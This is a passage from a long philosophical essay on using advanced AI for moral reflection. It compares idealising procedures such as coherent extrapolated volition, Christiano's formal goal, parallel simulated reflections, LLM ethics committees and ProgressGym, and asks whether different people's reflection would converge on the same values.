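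That seems right about slavery, but it can't be true of all moral progress. Animals and future generations cannot organise a boycott, and young children rarely can. All three have gained some legal protection because other people reasoned about their interests. Protest is good evidence of what people find unacceptable, but moral reflection that relied on it alone would neglect everyone unable to protest.

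Even if reflection produced an answer quickly, people would still need time to act on it. Dewey thought people could not change habits by willpower alone, and he placed his hopes in educating the young, which takes most of two decades per generation. Kellogg makes a similar point about groups, whose shared habits are hard to change by argument. AI might find better ways to change habits, but the public might also be slower to accept moral decisions that AI made quickly.

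*Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony* (Fuerstein, 2025) discusses the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's view that progress depends on how a change comes about, especially whether it involves learning and solving problems. On this view, a society that adopted a computer's correct answer without learning anything might not have made progress. Anderson's own theory leaves more room for machines. She thinks right and wrong depend on which principles everyone could accept, and she calls that a partly factual question, so a sufficiently good prediction could answer it.

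### Simulation as a substitute for experience

If an AI could simulate a society in enough detail, it might need only a few days to run fifty years of an experiment in living. The simulation would need to get several things right that real reformers got wrong.

First, a simulation would have to predict side effects. British abolitionists expected slavery to decline steadily once the slave trade ended, but it didn't, and a simulation built on their assumptions would have made the same mistake. It would also need accurate models of people who left few records, or it would repeat the abolitionists' failure to consult them. Finally, the simulated people would have to be able to refuse, organise and make demands the designers had never considered, because such demands shaped what free labour came to mean.

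Existing work is a long way from this. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on historical text from 1221 to 2022. They trained separate models for each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of each period. They measured the models' values with 5,104 questions covering 19 dimensions of value, such as how a model chooses between two moral rules in a dilemma. In one test, an AI sees how values changed up to a given century and scores well if its own values come close to those of later centuries.

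This test counts whatever happened later as progress. An AI that predicted the return of large-scale slavery in the New World would have scored well if later texts approved of it. The researchers also started from Meta's Llama 3 models, which had already been trained on modern text, so the "medieval" models may have retained some knowledge of later events. Nearly all the documents are in English, and for most of the period the people with the most cause for complaint wrote few of them. The project is useful for studying how recorded values change, but it can't show how people would respond to an arrangement that nobody has tried.

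A more realistic simulation would raise a moral problem, because the simulated people might be conscious. Clarke and Whittlestone discuss digital people, which are computer simulations that could plausibly be as conscious as humans. Yudkowsky placed the reflection inside an AI's model of human minds so that nobody would have to live through it. But if the model is detailed enough to replace lived experience, the simulated people may be living through it. For example, simulating a slave society to find out what is wrong with it could mean enslaving people.

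Running 1,000 simulated societies of a million people for fifty years each would create 50 billion years of life, more than everyone now on Earth lives through in six years. Kitcher is open to using technology for social experiments if all the participants give informed consent. But simulated people could not consent to being created for an experiment, and switching off the simulation at the end might amount to killing them.

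One possible compromise is to simulate most events in outline and add detail only where people's decisions depend on it. The AI could leave the worst episodes as summaries so that nobody would experience them. But it would have to know in advance which details mattered, and the history of abolition suggests that these are easy to miss. Using human volunteers in a virtual world would avoid the problem of consent, but they would live through the experiment at ordinary speed.

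Researchers could test how far to trust a simulation by having it predict the results of real social trials before the trials finish. It should predict participants' complaints as well as their average satisfaction. If it repeatedly missed objections that participants considered decisive, researchers would still need to ask people directly.

### How the slow part limits the total

Suppose a full reflection would take people 1,000 years, made up of 950 years of thinking, which AI could do 10,000 times as fast, and 50 years of lived experience, which nobody could speed up. With AI, the thinking would take about five weeks, but the experience would still take 50 years, so the whole reflection would be only about 20 times as fast.

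In general, if *s* is the share of deliberation that cannot be sped up and AI does the rest *k* times as fast, the time required is 1,000 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) years. Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. The table keeps *k* at 10,000 and varies *s*.

| Share that cannot be sped up | Total time | Overall speed-up |
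|---|---|---|
| None | 5 weeks | 10,000 times |
| 0.1% | 1.1 years | about 900 times |
| 1% | 10.1 years | about 99 times |
| 5% | 50.1 years | about 20 times |
| 20% | 200.1 years | about 5 times |
| 50% | 500 years | about 2 times |

If lived experience takes up 5 per cent of the original time, making the AI another hundred times faster would save only about five weeks, while cutting that share to 4 per cent would save ten years. To finish in three years, the share could be no more than about 0.3 per cent.

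Nobody knows the true share, and it could change. Better thinking could rule out bad experiments before anyone tries them. Societies could also run several trials at once. If the 50 years consisted of five independent ten-year trials, five places could finish them all in ten years. But if each trial depended on the results of the one before, they would still take 50 years. The longest chain of experiences that have to happen in order therefore limits how much time can be saved, and Kitcher's comparison with transport suggests that some chains could be long.

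Advanced AI could help people catch up on moral arguments they started late, but it could not shorten a ten-year trial. Governments that hope to use it for moral reflection therefore have good reason to begin slow work such as trials now. Kitcher praises France's Citizens' Convention on Climate as a first step and would like similar assemblies all over the world, which could then talk to one another. They could also choose which new arrangements to try, and people living under those arrangements could start reporting problems years before a superintelligence was available to study the results.

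## Choosing a procedure for machine-assisted moral reflection

Before machines can take over any of the thinking, somebody has to tell them what to compute. "Work out what is right" is too vague to program, because it leaves open whose moral views to start from, how to improve them and when to stop. An idealising procedure specifies these details. The table compares five designs, of which only the last two exist as working software.

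| Design | What goes in | What the machine does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Models of the minds of everyone alive | Predicts what they would want if they were wiser | Actions that their improved wishes agree on |
| Christiano's formal goal | A mathematical description of one person's brain | Estimates what that person would conclude in an ideal simulated setting | A score for every possible outcome |
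| Parallel personal reflection | One person's values and many ways of reflecting on them | Simulates a long reflection for each | A range of conclusions |
| Simulated committee | A dilemma, a list of options and a cast of characters | Plays the characters as they debate and vote | A vote and a transcript |
| Learning from history | Texts from past centuries | Models how values changed and projects the trend | Predicted future values |

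### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI begins with a model of each living person's mind. It gives these imagined people more knowledge, time and experience of one another, and makes them more like the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky illustrates this last change with Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but in fact he hates Steve, and he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI would not count the murder as something Fred wants.

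Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust such a prediction. Spread is how unpredictable the improved wish is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the person as they are now.

When people's improved wishes conflict, the AI considers how strong and clear they are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent might cancel out a mild, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about. If people's distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake they have. If people's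 wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely rather than guess.

Within two days, Yudkowsky decided that in writing these rules he had confused a good way to live with a good way to begin. A rule requiring compromise is very hard to remove if people have to compromise on removing it, so he wanted the first version of the AI to be able to rewrite its own rules completely. He added, "I may scrap coherent extrapolated volition entirely in 2005." He kept the idea, but later, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he called it far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI. He thought developers should first build a system for some limited task that removes the immediate danger, and try extrapolated volition with their second.

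He would include everyone now alive and nobody else. If animals or the dead deserve a say, people's improved selves can decide to give them one, whereas including them from the start could make a mistake permanent. He admits that the same reasoning would let the AI's builders count only themselves and trust their own improved selves to include everyone else. He replies, partly on political grounds, that living people can object to being left out and that everyone alive is an obvious group to agree on. He also includes young children and isolated tribes, who can't object, because leaving them out would be unfair.

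The result could still be monstrous. In 2004 Yudkowsky acknowledged that a selfish majority of 80 per cent might let anyone with a computer create innocent beings and torture them. He refused to add a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. In his later account, the AI would work out what everyone's improved selves want, and the improved selves of the project's contributors would vote on whether to accept the result. If they voted no, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everybody else if they had unchecked power. If they voted no again, the AI would shut down. This fallback might prevent a disaster, but it gives a veto to the people who built the AI.

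Another safeguard is a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or stop it. Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks checking the result of such a machine and rejecting it because it contained no glorious deaths in battle. But if they didn't check, a programming error could destroy them. The judge therefore has to distinguish a moral improvement from a malfunction when both may look horrifying.

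Other critics doubt that people's existing moral attitudes and capacities are a sound starting point for reflection. *Coherent extrapolated volition* depends on people having something in them that can grow wise, but *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* argues that the proposal has no theory of what that is. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider whether evolution shaped people's moral attitudes for reasons unrelated to moral truth. For example, if people favour their relatives only because doing so spread their genes, more knowledge and time might just give them a more elaborate defence of favouritism. This is a serious problem for a moral realist, but an antirealist might not mind where the attitudes came from, as long as people still endorsed them after learning their history.

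### Aiming at morality itself

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers two alternatives that do not rely entirely on what people want. In one, moral rightness, designers tell the AI to do what is morally right and rely on its superior intelligence to work out what that is. They then don't have to decide whose wishes to include or how easily a minority can block the rest. But the instruction makes sense only if moral truths exist, and people might hate the result. If the right action is whatever produces the most pleasure, the AI might convert all available matter, including human bodies, into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

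Moral permissibility is a less demanding target than doing what is morally best. The AI does whatever humanity's extrapolated volition prefers among the morally permissible options. Bostrom's version also tells it to shut down if moral realism is false. Aiming for permissibility would protect people if morality allows them to keep something for themselves, such as one galaxy out of billions. On the strictest forms of utilitarianism, however, only the best available action is permissible, so the two targets would require the same actions.

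*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) outlines a similar arrangement for more ordinary machines. A universal layer sets a minimum moral standard, and a local layer weighs arguments from several ethical traditions and cultures within that standard. The slow system that does this weighing would then train faster ones for use when time is short. The universal layer is the hard part, because people disagree about which acts are never permissible.

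### Christiano's formal version

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI alignment researcher Christiano tries to turn the general idea into a precise goal. He starts with a mathematical description of a particular person's brain, then defines an imaginary setting in which this person has enormous computing power and as long as they need to think. Eventually the person writes down a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The real AI tries to make that score as high as it can.

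Nobody has to run the simulation that defines the goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the goal to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2<sup>100</sup>, which is exactly defined though nobody could count them. Mathematicians can still estimate it closely, and an AI might similarly estimate what the person would write. The essay objects that Christiano assumes morality is about scoring outcomes. Even if the person gave broken promises a very low score, an AI that maximised the total would break one promise to prevent two others from being broken.

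Christiano said this was the first precise goal he knew of that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences", but he did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. The simulated person might go mad or talk themselves into something foolish after a million years of thought. They might also try to work out what the real AI will do, which could give the AI a way to influence its own goal.

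A later version, in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, gives the person only a few days for each question but lets them consult an oracle. The oracle answers any other question with whatever the person would have concluded by the same process. To find out whether White can win a game of chess, the person could ask about the position after each possible move. Each answer would depend on similar questions about later positions, until the game reached checkmate.

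Let *J*(*Q*) be an oracle's answer to question *Q*, and let *R<sub>J</sub>*(*Q*) be the answer a person gives after consulting that oracle for a few days. The oracle expresses the person's considered judgement if *J*(*Q*) = *R<sub>J</sub>*(*Q*) for every question, so that further thought changes nothing. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such oracle exists if its answers can be partly random. In practice, a powerful prediction program would replace the oracle and answer 99 per cent of questions by predicting the person's response. The person would work out answers to the other 1 per cent to keep the program's predictions accurate.

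An oracle can be stable and still be bad. Arbital's example is an answer so infectious that anyone who reads it repeats it in response to every question, and further thought would never dislodge it. A four-year-old with an oracle would also have poor views on economics, because the child wouldn't know what to ask. Christiano's approach assumes that adults know enough to ask good questions and check the answers. That is plausible for chess, but in ethics adults may be more like the four-year-old.

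### Many reflections in parallel

A person could compare many idealised reflections instead of relying on one. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make thinking inexpensive enough that each person could run billions of reflections, each simulating millions of years of thought. The simulations would have different starting points and use different methods. Some might give more weight to moral intuitions and others to simple theories. They could also differ in how they resolve contradictions, which arguments they accept and how far they let the person move from their present values.

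Suppose someone concludes in nearly every simulation that factory farming is wrong, but changes their mind about creating new lives whenever they hear the arguments in a different order. They would have good reason to trust their conclusion about factory farming and be cautious about any conclusion on creating new lives. If they had reflected only once, they would have reached a firm answer to each question without learning that the second depended on the order of the arguments.

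The number of simulations matters much less than their independence. If the correlation between the errors of any two is *r*, then averaging *n* of them is about as accurate as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a billion simulations are only as good as ten independent ones. Simulations that all use the same AI model could easily make the same mistake, so it would help to use models from several developers who trained them differently.

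People also have to accept the results. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of reflection, they might see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but few people would cancel the present because of that. Explaining the conclusion might not persuade them, just as a short talk would not have convinced a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC that online privacy is important. Different people might also reach conflicting conclusions after reflection, which this procedure alone can't resolve.

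### Simulated committees

Researchers can already simulate moral debate on a small scale. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a system in which language models play the members of an ethics committee. Anyone can edit the plain text files that set out each character's moral commitments, preferred questions and reading list. The characters make opening statements, rebut one another and vote in secret, and the system records every prompt and reply.

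In the test case, a hospital had too few ventilators during the COVID pandemic. Two six-member panels chose among four policies. Each panel included a consequentialist, an intensive care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist. One panel also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, while the other had a Kantian and a legal specialist.

Both panels voted 4–2 to rank patients by their chance of survival and break ties with a lottery that slightly favoured deprived areas and health workers, but three of the four characters who sat on both panels changed their votes. On the first panel, the nurse and the consequentialist wanted to move ventilators to patients with better prospects. Both switched to the majority's policy when the legal specialist warned that moving ventilators might be unlawful. The virtue ethicist stopped supporting that policy and joined the Kantian,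 who held that a ventilator should never be withdrawn for someone else's benefit.

The new members may have caused these changes, but language models can also give different answers when nothing has changed. Researchers would need to run each panel many times to tell the two effects apart. The characters also cited studies that don't exist, and nobody had checked whether the characters fairly represented the people and theories they were meant to. For these reasons, the Uehiro Oxford Institute post describes ADEPT as a laboratory for moral reasoning, not an oracle. It can reveal arguments that a real committee might miss, but four votes out of six are no reason to think a policy is right.

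### Learning from past moral change

ProgressGym treats moral progress as a pattern that an AI can learn from historical texts. Qiu and colleagues set the AI three tasks. The first is to keep up with people's values as they change from century to century, and the second is to predict later values. The third includes the AI's influence on people. The researchers train the model that represents a century's people on the AI's replies, then check whether that model's values move ahead of real history or fall behind.

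The scoring for the second task is a poor test of a procedure meant to find moral errors that everyone still makes. For each of the nine centuries, the AI gets credit for its closest match with that century or any later one. Suppose an AI matches one century's values perfectly and has nothing in common with the others. It scores 3 out of 9 if that century is the third in the series, and 9 out of 9 if it is the ninth, which is the present one. An AI that copied today's values would therefore get full marks, while one that had discovered such an error might lose marks for it.

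Yudkowsky has a more general objection to predicting what people will think in a thousand years. An AI would affect the outcome it was predicting, and in a future without AI, people might accidentally alter their brains so that they felt only bliss. He would count a change in people's views as progress only if it came from something like learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. Researchers could apply this test to historical data by separating changes that followed new evidence from those that followed a conquest. Historians would often disagree about the cause, but even a rough sorting would be better than assuming that each century was wiser than the last.

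### One question, two procedures

Suppose a world government is deciding whether to create a trillion digital minds that will lead mildly pleasant lives of service. Designers could make the minds enjoy their work and never complain, but Forethought warns that their servitude might still be wrong. Totalism would count the lives as a huge gain, while a critical-level view would count them as a huge loss if their welfare fell below its threshold. Better information about the minds would not settle which theory to use.

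Suppose an AI using coherent extrapolated volition predicts that, of every 100 people, 60 would mildly favour a proposal (strength 1 each), 10 would strongly oppose it (strength 8 each), and 30 wouldn't mind either way. The result depends on how the designers told the AI to add these preferences up.

| Designers' rule | For | Against | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count people | 60 | 10 | Create them |
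| Count strength of feeling | 60 | 80 | Don't create them |
| Count strength, and include 5 existing digital minds per 100 people, each in favour with a strength of 8 | 100 | 80 | Create them |
| The same, but require twice as much support as opposition | 100 | 80 | Don't create them |

A trillion digital minds would outnumber living humans by more than 100 to 1, so if they could vote, the decision to create them might determine every later decision.

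To avoid creating conscious simulations, the AI would also have to simplify its models of people. Yudkowsky worried that this could bias its predictions, especially about what people would decide counts as a conscious simulation, a question the government needs answered.

If a simulated committee of two totalists, two critical-level theorists and two cautious lawyers can only choose between creating the trillion minds and never creating them, the lawyers join the critical-level theorists and the committee votes 4–2 against. If a trial with a thousand minds is also an option, it beats either alternative 4–2 in a direct vote. The totalists prefer a trial to nothing, the critical-level theorists prefer it to a trillion minds, and the lawyers like it best. If two engineers who agree with the totalists replace the critical-level theorists, the committee votes 4–2 to create all trillion minds.

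The designers of either procedure can therefore change its answer even if the facts about digital minds stay the same. The committee's advantage is that anyone can see who had a seat and which options were available. With extrapolated volition, the equivalent choices would be hidden in the rules for predicting and weighing billions of wishes, so its designers would have to publish those rules and show how the decision changed when they altered them.

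### The regress

Choosing among these procedures is itself a value judgement. People could reflect before making it, but they would have to choose a procedure for that reflection too, and so on. Forethought points out that this is especially awkward for people who think morality depends on each person's own attitudes. They can't easily claim that one way of idealising those attitudes is objectively correct, since doubts about objective correctness led them to their view.

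Realists have a clearer standard, the moral truth, but nobody can check a procedure against it without already knowing some of that truth. So realists would have to judge procedures partly by whether they give sensible answers to easy cases, and people's present values affect which answers seem sensible.

Yudkowsky replies that the first procedure only has to be good enough to improve itself. It can work out what people would mean by wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then what those wiser people would mean by it, and continue until the answer stops changing. Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, is similarly unconvinced that people must settle the theory of rational choice themselves before leaving it to an AI.

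However, the process may stop in different places depending on where it starts. Suppose a procedure gives simple theories a weight *x* over intuitions, from 0 to 1, and each revision replaces *x* with 3*x*² − 2*x*³. A procedure that starts at 0.51 ends up at 1 and relies entirely on theory, while one that starts at 0.49 ends up at 0 and relies entirely on intuition. Each then fully meets its own standards, so further revision changes nothing. The formula is invented, but it shows how repeated self-correction can magnify a small difference between two designers. Yudkowsky recognised that there might be several stable endpoints and was prepared to accept any that was a nice place to live. That is reasonable if they are all good, but someone would have to judge whether they were.

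He also argues that people can agree on a method while they disagree about the answer. Two scientists who dispute the mass of an electron would both object to an AI with the other's figure built in, but they could accept one that weighs the evidence. The comparison works best before anyone knows the results, but people with strong moral views may be able to guess which procedure will favour them. A campaigner for animals, for instance, would see at once that the result could depend on whether animals' wishes count. Scientists also have measurements to settle their dispute.

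Adding a human judge at the end does not remove the regress. *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI* points out that if the judge is an idealised version of a real person, the off switch goes to whatever mind the chosen procedure happens to produce. An ordinary person would be independent of the procedure but might reject real moral progress. Yudkowsky suspects that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000.

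The regress is still a weak argument for avoiding these procedures altogether. Programming in today's values would also be a value judgement, and so would leaving the future to whoever happens to win a war or an election. It is more useful to ask how much harm a mistaken choice would do and whether people could correct it later. By that standard, a procedure that can revise itself is better than a fixed list of values, and one that only gives advice is safer than one that acts on its own conclusions.

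The sensible course is to run several different procedures and take irreversible steps only when most of them agree. Requiring unanimity would be too strict. If 20 procedures each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a good plan, at least one would object 64 per cent of the time. If it took three objections to block a plan, good plans would be blocked only about 8 per cent of the time. Procedures with similar designs would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figures would differ.

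The designers should choose the procedures and the number of objections before they see any results. Yudkowsky would allow a team at most three attempts at defining what humanity wants, because a team that looked through sixteen answers for one it liked would itself be choosing the answer.

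## Whether different people's reflection would reach the same values

A rule that allows irreversible steps only when most reflection procedures agree is useful if they often do. If careful reflection leads people to different values, the rule would block nearly all such steps, and reflection based on a few people's values could leave everyone else with a future they reject.

Many people expect reflection to lead different people to the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, report that a surprising number of people, including some antirealists, think even a single ruler of the whole world would have a good chance of producing a near-best future. They expect that with enough time and help, the ruler would work out what is good and then do it.

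MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree, and they give their full argument in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. They ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes a future good and be motivated to act on it. They start from the premise, which they defend in a companion essay, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve even half the value of the best feasible one. They compare reaching such a future to sailing to a small, distant island, which a crew will miss if it steers a few degrees off course. Two people who agree about nearly everything could therefore each think the other's ideal future would waste most of what matters.

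### Wanting what is best, whatever it is

Reflection can change what people do only if they are willing to change their aims. Philosophers mark the difference between people who are willing and people who are not with the terms *de re* and *de dicto*. Suppose Bob asks to see a shop's manager because the manager is his friend. He wants to see the manager *de re*, meaning that particular person, so he doesn't want to see whoever has the job if his friend has left. If he instead has a complaint for whoever is in charge, he wants to see the manager *de dicto*, meaning whoever fits the description.

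People can want to do good de re or de dicto. If Alice fights poverty and would carry on even if she learned that something else was better, she is pursuing the good de re. If she would switch, she is pursuing it de dicto. An AI that might tell her she has the wrong goal is of much use to her only in the second case, because she then has a reason to find out what is best.

Some philosophers, following Bernard Williams, find de dicto motivation (wanting to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be) unattractive. Most people would rather have a friend who helps them out of affection than one who helps because helping is the best act available. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, replies that if very few futures are near-best, we would reach one only by coincidence unless somebody was trying to. But he and Moorhouse doubt that this motive is common. They think most people simply want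 more of the things they like, including their own power.

### Present agreement and past progress

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Forethought's essay argues that much of this agreement exists because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Hedonists think only pleasant experiences make a life go well, while others think satisfying the person's preferences does. Both want people to be healthy. With advanced technology, however, each side could create exactly the lives it thinks best. The hedonist's ideal might be unbroken bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the other side could consider nearly worthless.

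Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Finally, people may agree because they have reflected so little. Two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. MacAskill models reflection as a random walk, in which the average gap between two people grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart.

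This model assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together, which is the point in dispute. Suppose two people's views move along a line, with random steps of typical size 1. After 10,000 steps, the typical gap between them is about 141. If each step also takes them a tenth of the way back towards a common point, the typical gap never grows much beyond 3. Even a modest pull can therefore keep people's views close together over many random steps.

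The decline of slavery and the spread of democracy and women's rights may be weaker evidence than they seem that reflection leads people toward the same values. People today learned their values from the same history they are judging, so they would probably see it as progress wherever it had led. MacAskill illustrates this by quoting Douglas Hofstadter's image of friends spread out along a beach at sunset, each of whom sees a line of light on the water pointing straight at them.

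Other causes could explain the trend. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, an advantage that could disappear once AI does most of the work. Values may not be converging overall. MacAskill cites a study by Jackson and Medvedev, which he had not vetted, that found Western countries and the rest of the world had moved further apart over 40 years on issues such as divorce and euthanasia.

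Whether history shows progress depends partly on the moral theory used to judge it. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people. A totalist, who judges outcomes by the total amount of wellbeing, could therefore see smaller families as an enormous loss. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

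These objections show that past moral progress is weak evidence of future convergence, but not that the progress was an illusion. When people changed their minds because they corrected a factual mistake, as some did about slavery, there is good reason to expect more changes of that kind. The objections are stronger against changes that came from conquest or economic convenience.

### Advice, abundance and patience

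Advice from a superintelligent AI should settle many disputes. Two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may disagree only about its consequences, and an AI could show which of them is right. It could also point out errors in reasoning that people would recognise once shown. The remaining disagreements would be between people who start from different values and make no mistakes.

People may also refuse to let an adviser question their basic aims. Forethought's essay points out that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, then ask them how to put it into practice. An environmentalist or a religious believer could likewise tell an AI to reflect for as long as needed but never to question their central commitment.

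Abundance offers a different kind of hope, because people may run out of things to buy for themselves. MacAskill models a person's utility as *U* = *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on others. Each extra dollar of *x* adds less than the one before, while each dollar of *y* adds the same amount. Suppose someone values an extra dollar of each equally once they spend $10 million a year on themselves. With an income of $5 million they would give nothing away, but with $1 billion they would give away 99 per cent. If powerful people become millions of times richer, even those with only a faint wish to do good could therefore spend most of their money on it.

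Today's billionaires do not seem to fit this pattern. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. The $50 billion is an estimate that assumes giving is proportional to wealth. People with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth.

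However, MacAskill notes that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and that giving may make up 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend. They could also give away some of the reinvested money later. The 6 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence against the hope that abundance makes people generous.

A better objection is that selfish desires may never be fully satisfied. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies as a hobby, or insist on a bigger monument than a rival's. People who do spend their fortunes on a cause may also choose a bad one.

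The third hope is that altruists will gain influence over time because they are more patient. They may save more than other people because they care about those who will live later, so their share of the world's wealth would grow. Suppose they start with 1 per cent, and their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 per cent. They would own half of everything after about 240 years, but only 1.2 per cent after ten years. If people make the decisive choices during an intelligence explosion, the altruists' share will have had almost no time to grow. Selfish or fanatical people can also be patient, so their share could grow in the same way.

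### A problem for realists and antirealists alike

If moral realism is true, everyone has the same moral truth to find, which makes agreement more likely. But people may dislike a truth that does not depend on what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to seem alien, and they doubt that learning it would be enough to make people act on it.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. Internalists think they do. If so, people with a lot to lose may avoid learning the moral truth, just as some avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe an act is wrong and feel no less inclined to do it. If they are right, everyone could accept the correct view and act as they did before, like people who agree that they should give more to charity but never do.

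This part of the argument depends on a guess about how strange the moral truth would seem to people. If the truth is mostly that suffering is bad no matter who suffers, many people already accept some of it and would hardly find it alien, though they might still fail to act on it.

Antirealists have a different problem. On the simplest antirealist view, one outcome is better than another if I prefer it, so people would converge on the correct view only if everyone else adopted my present preferences. A more plausible view is that the better outcome is the one my idealised self would prefer. Convergence would then require different people's idealised selves to agree.

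Facts and logic may leave too much open for different people's reflection to reach the same values. Forethought's essay calls these open choices "free parameters" and shows that many remain even between two classical utilitarians. Both want as much happiness as possible, but they would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a puzzle and reading a tragedy seem to share no distinctive quality. If he was right, "the most pleasure" does not specify a single goal.

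People could also end up with different values because they disagree about how much better it is to have more of a good thing. Suppose two people agree on every fact, but one values happy planets in proportion to their number and the other in proportion to the square root of their number. For the whole future, they can choose either a million happy planets for certain or a one-in-ten chance of 20 million. The first person takes the gamble, because it yields 2 million planets on average. The second refuses, because by the square-root measure the certain million is worth 1,000 and the gamble is worth only about 447 on average.

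The idealising procedure has free parameters too, such as the weight it gives to intuitions, and antirealists have no objective standard for setting them.

### Why an idealised self should have authority

Some philosophers question whether antirealists should idealise people's desires at all. David Enoch pressed this objection in his 2005 paper "Why Idealize?", as Sobel explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). Changing a watch's batteries makes sense because the watch might show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, new batteries could not make it more accurate. Enoch argues that improving people's desires similarly makes sense only if there are independent values for those desires to track. His objection does not apply to philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

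Sobel, who is concerned with what is good for an individual, replies with the example of an ice cream taste test. A careful tester would vary the order of the flavours and give people time to clear their palates. These precautions make sure that people are reacting to the ice cream rather than to leftover toothpaste, and they don't assume that one flavour is objectively best. Similarly, better information lets people respond to what their options are really like.

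That is a good reason to inform people before asking what they want, but it does not suggest that they will agree. Two people with clean palates may still prefer different flavours. The argument also gives less support to more drastic changes, such as making someone a thousand times more intelligent, because these could change their tastes as well as their knowledge.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose essay on the limits of idealised values MacAskill cites to support his argument, imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that reflect light in intricate patterns, though it admits that the patterns are probably not conscious and that it can't explain their appeal to an ordinary human. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, but his improved self says that would be a terrible mistake. He can't check whether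 it has gained an insight or gone wrong, because its opinion is supposed to determine the right answer.

Carlsmith considers several ways to choose a trustworthy procedure for reflection. Full information is not enough, since it does not settle conflicts between values. People could rely on their current views about how to reflect, but those views may also conflict or be mistaken. They could ask their idealised selves, but someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would also endorse the process that produced that outlook. He concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing, with no guarantee that a correct answer exists.

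He does allow for some agreement, since hardly any plausible version of himself would want to torture cats or spend the world's resources on eating bricks. Even if idealised selves can't agree on the best future, they may agree that many futures are terrible, which is much easier.

### The order in which people learn things

A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* asks what order people should learn things in if they plan to solve ethics by first learning a great many facts. They might begin with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, and whichever they began with would affect how they understood the others, even if they had perfect memories.

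The order in which someone encounters evidence need not affect the factual beliefs they end up with. Someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies their starting odds by a number for each new piece of evidence. If the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 4, and one piece of evidence multiplies them by 10 while another halves them, the final odds are 5 to 4 whichever piece comes first.

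Values may not work like this, because an experience can change what a person cares about and therefore how they respond to the next one. Pólya's urn is a simple model of what could happen. A bag contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The proportion of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

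Suppose red balls stand for arguments for liberty and blue balls for arguments for equality, and each argument makes others on the same side more persuasive. Everyone would eventually reach a stable view, but two people who started with identical values would have only a 19 per cent chance of finishing within ten percentage points of each other. Each might reasonably feel that reflection had worked, since their own view had stopped changing.

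In the same discussion, another commenter argued that people have no "true values" for reflection to find and that they build new ones when they enter unfamiliar situations. The first commenter replied with the example of factoring a huge number into primes. Someone who spends a century using the best available method may still miss a factor, so even the best method can fail to find the truth. A third participant pointed out that a number has the same factors whatever method people use, while an antirealist thinks the method helps to create the values. This is Enoch's watch problem again, so antirealists can't dismiss an unwelcome result of reflection as a failure to find the truth.

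### Reasons to expect convergence

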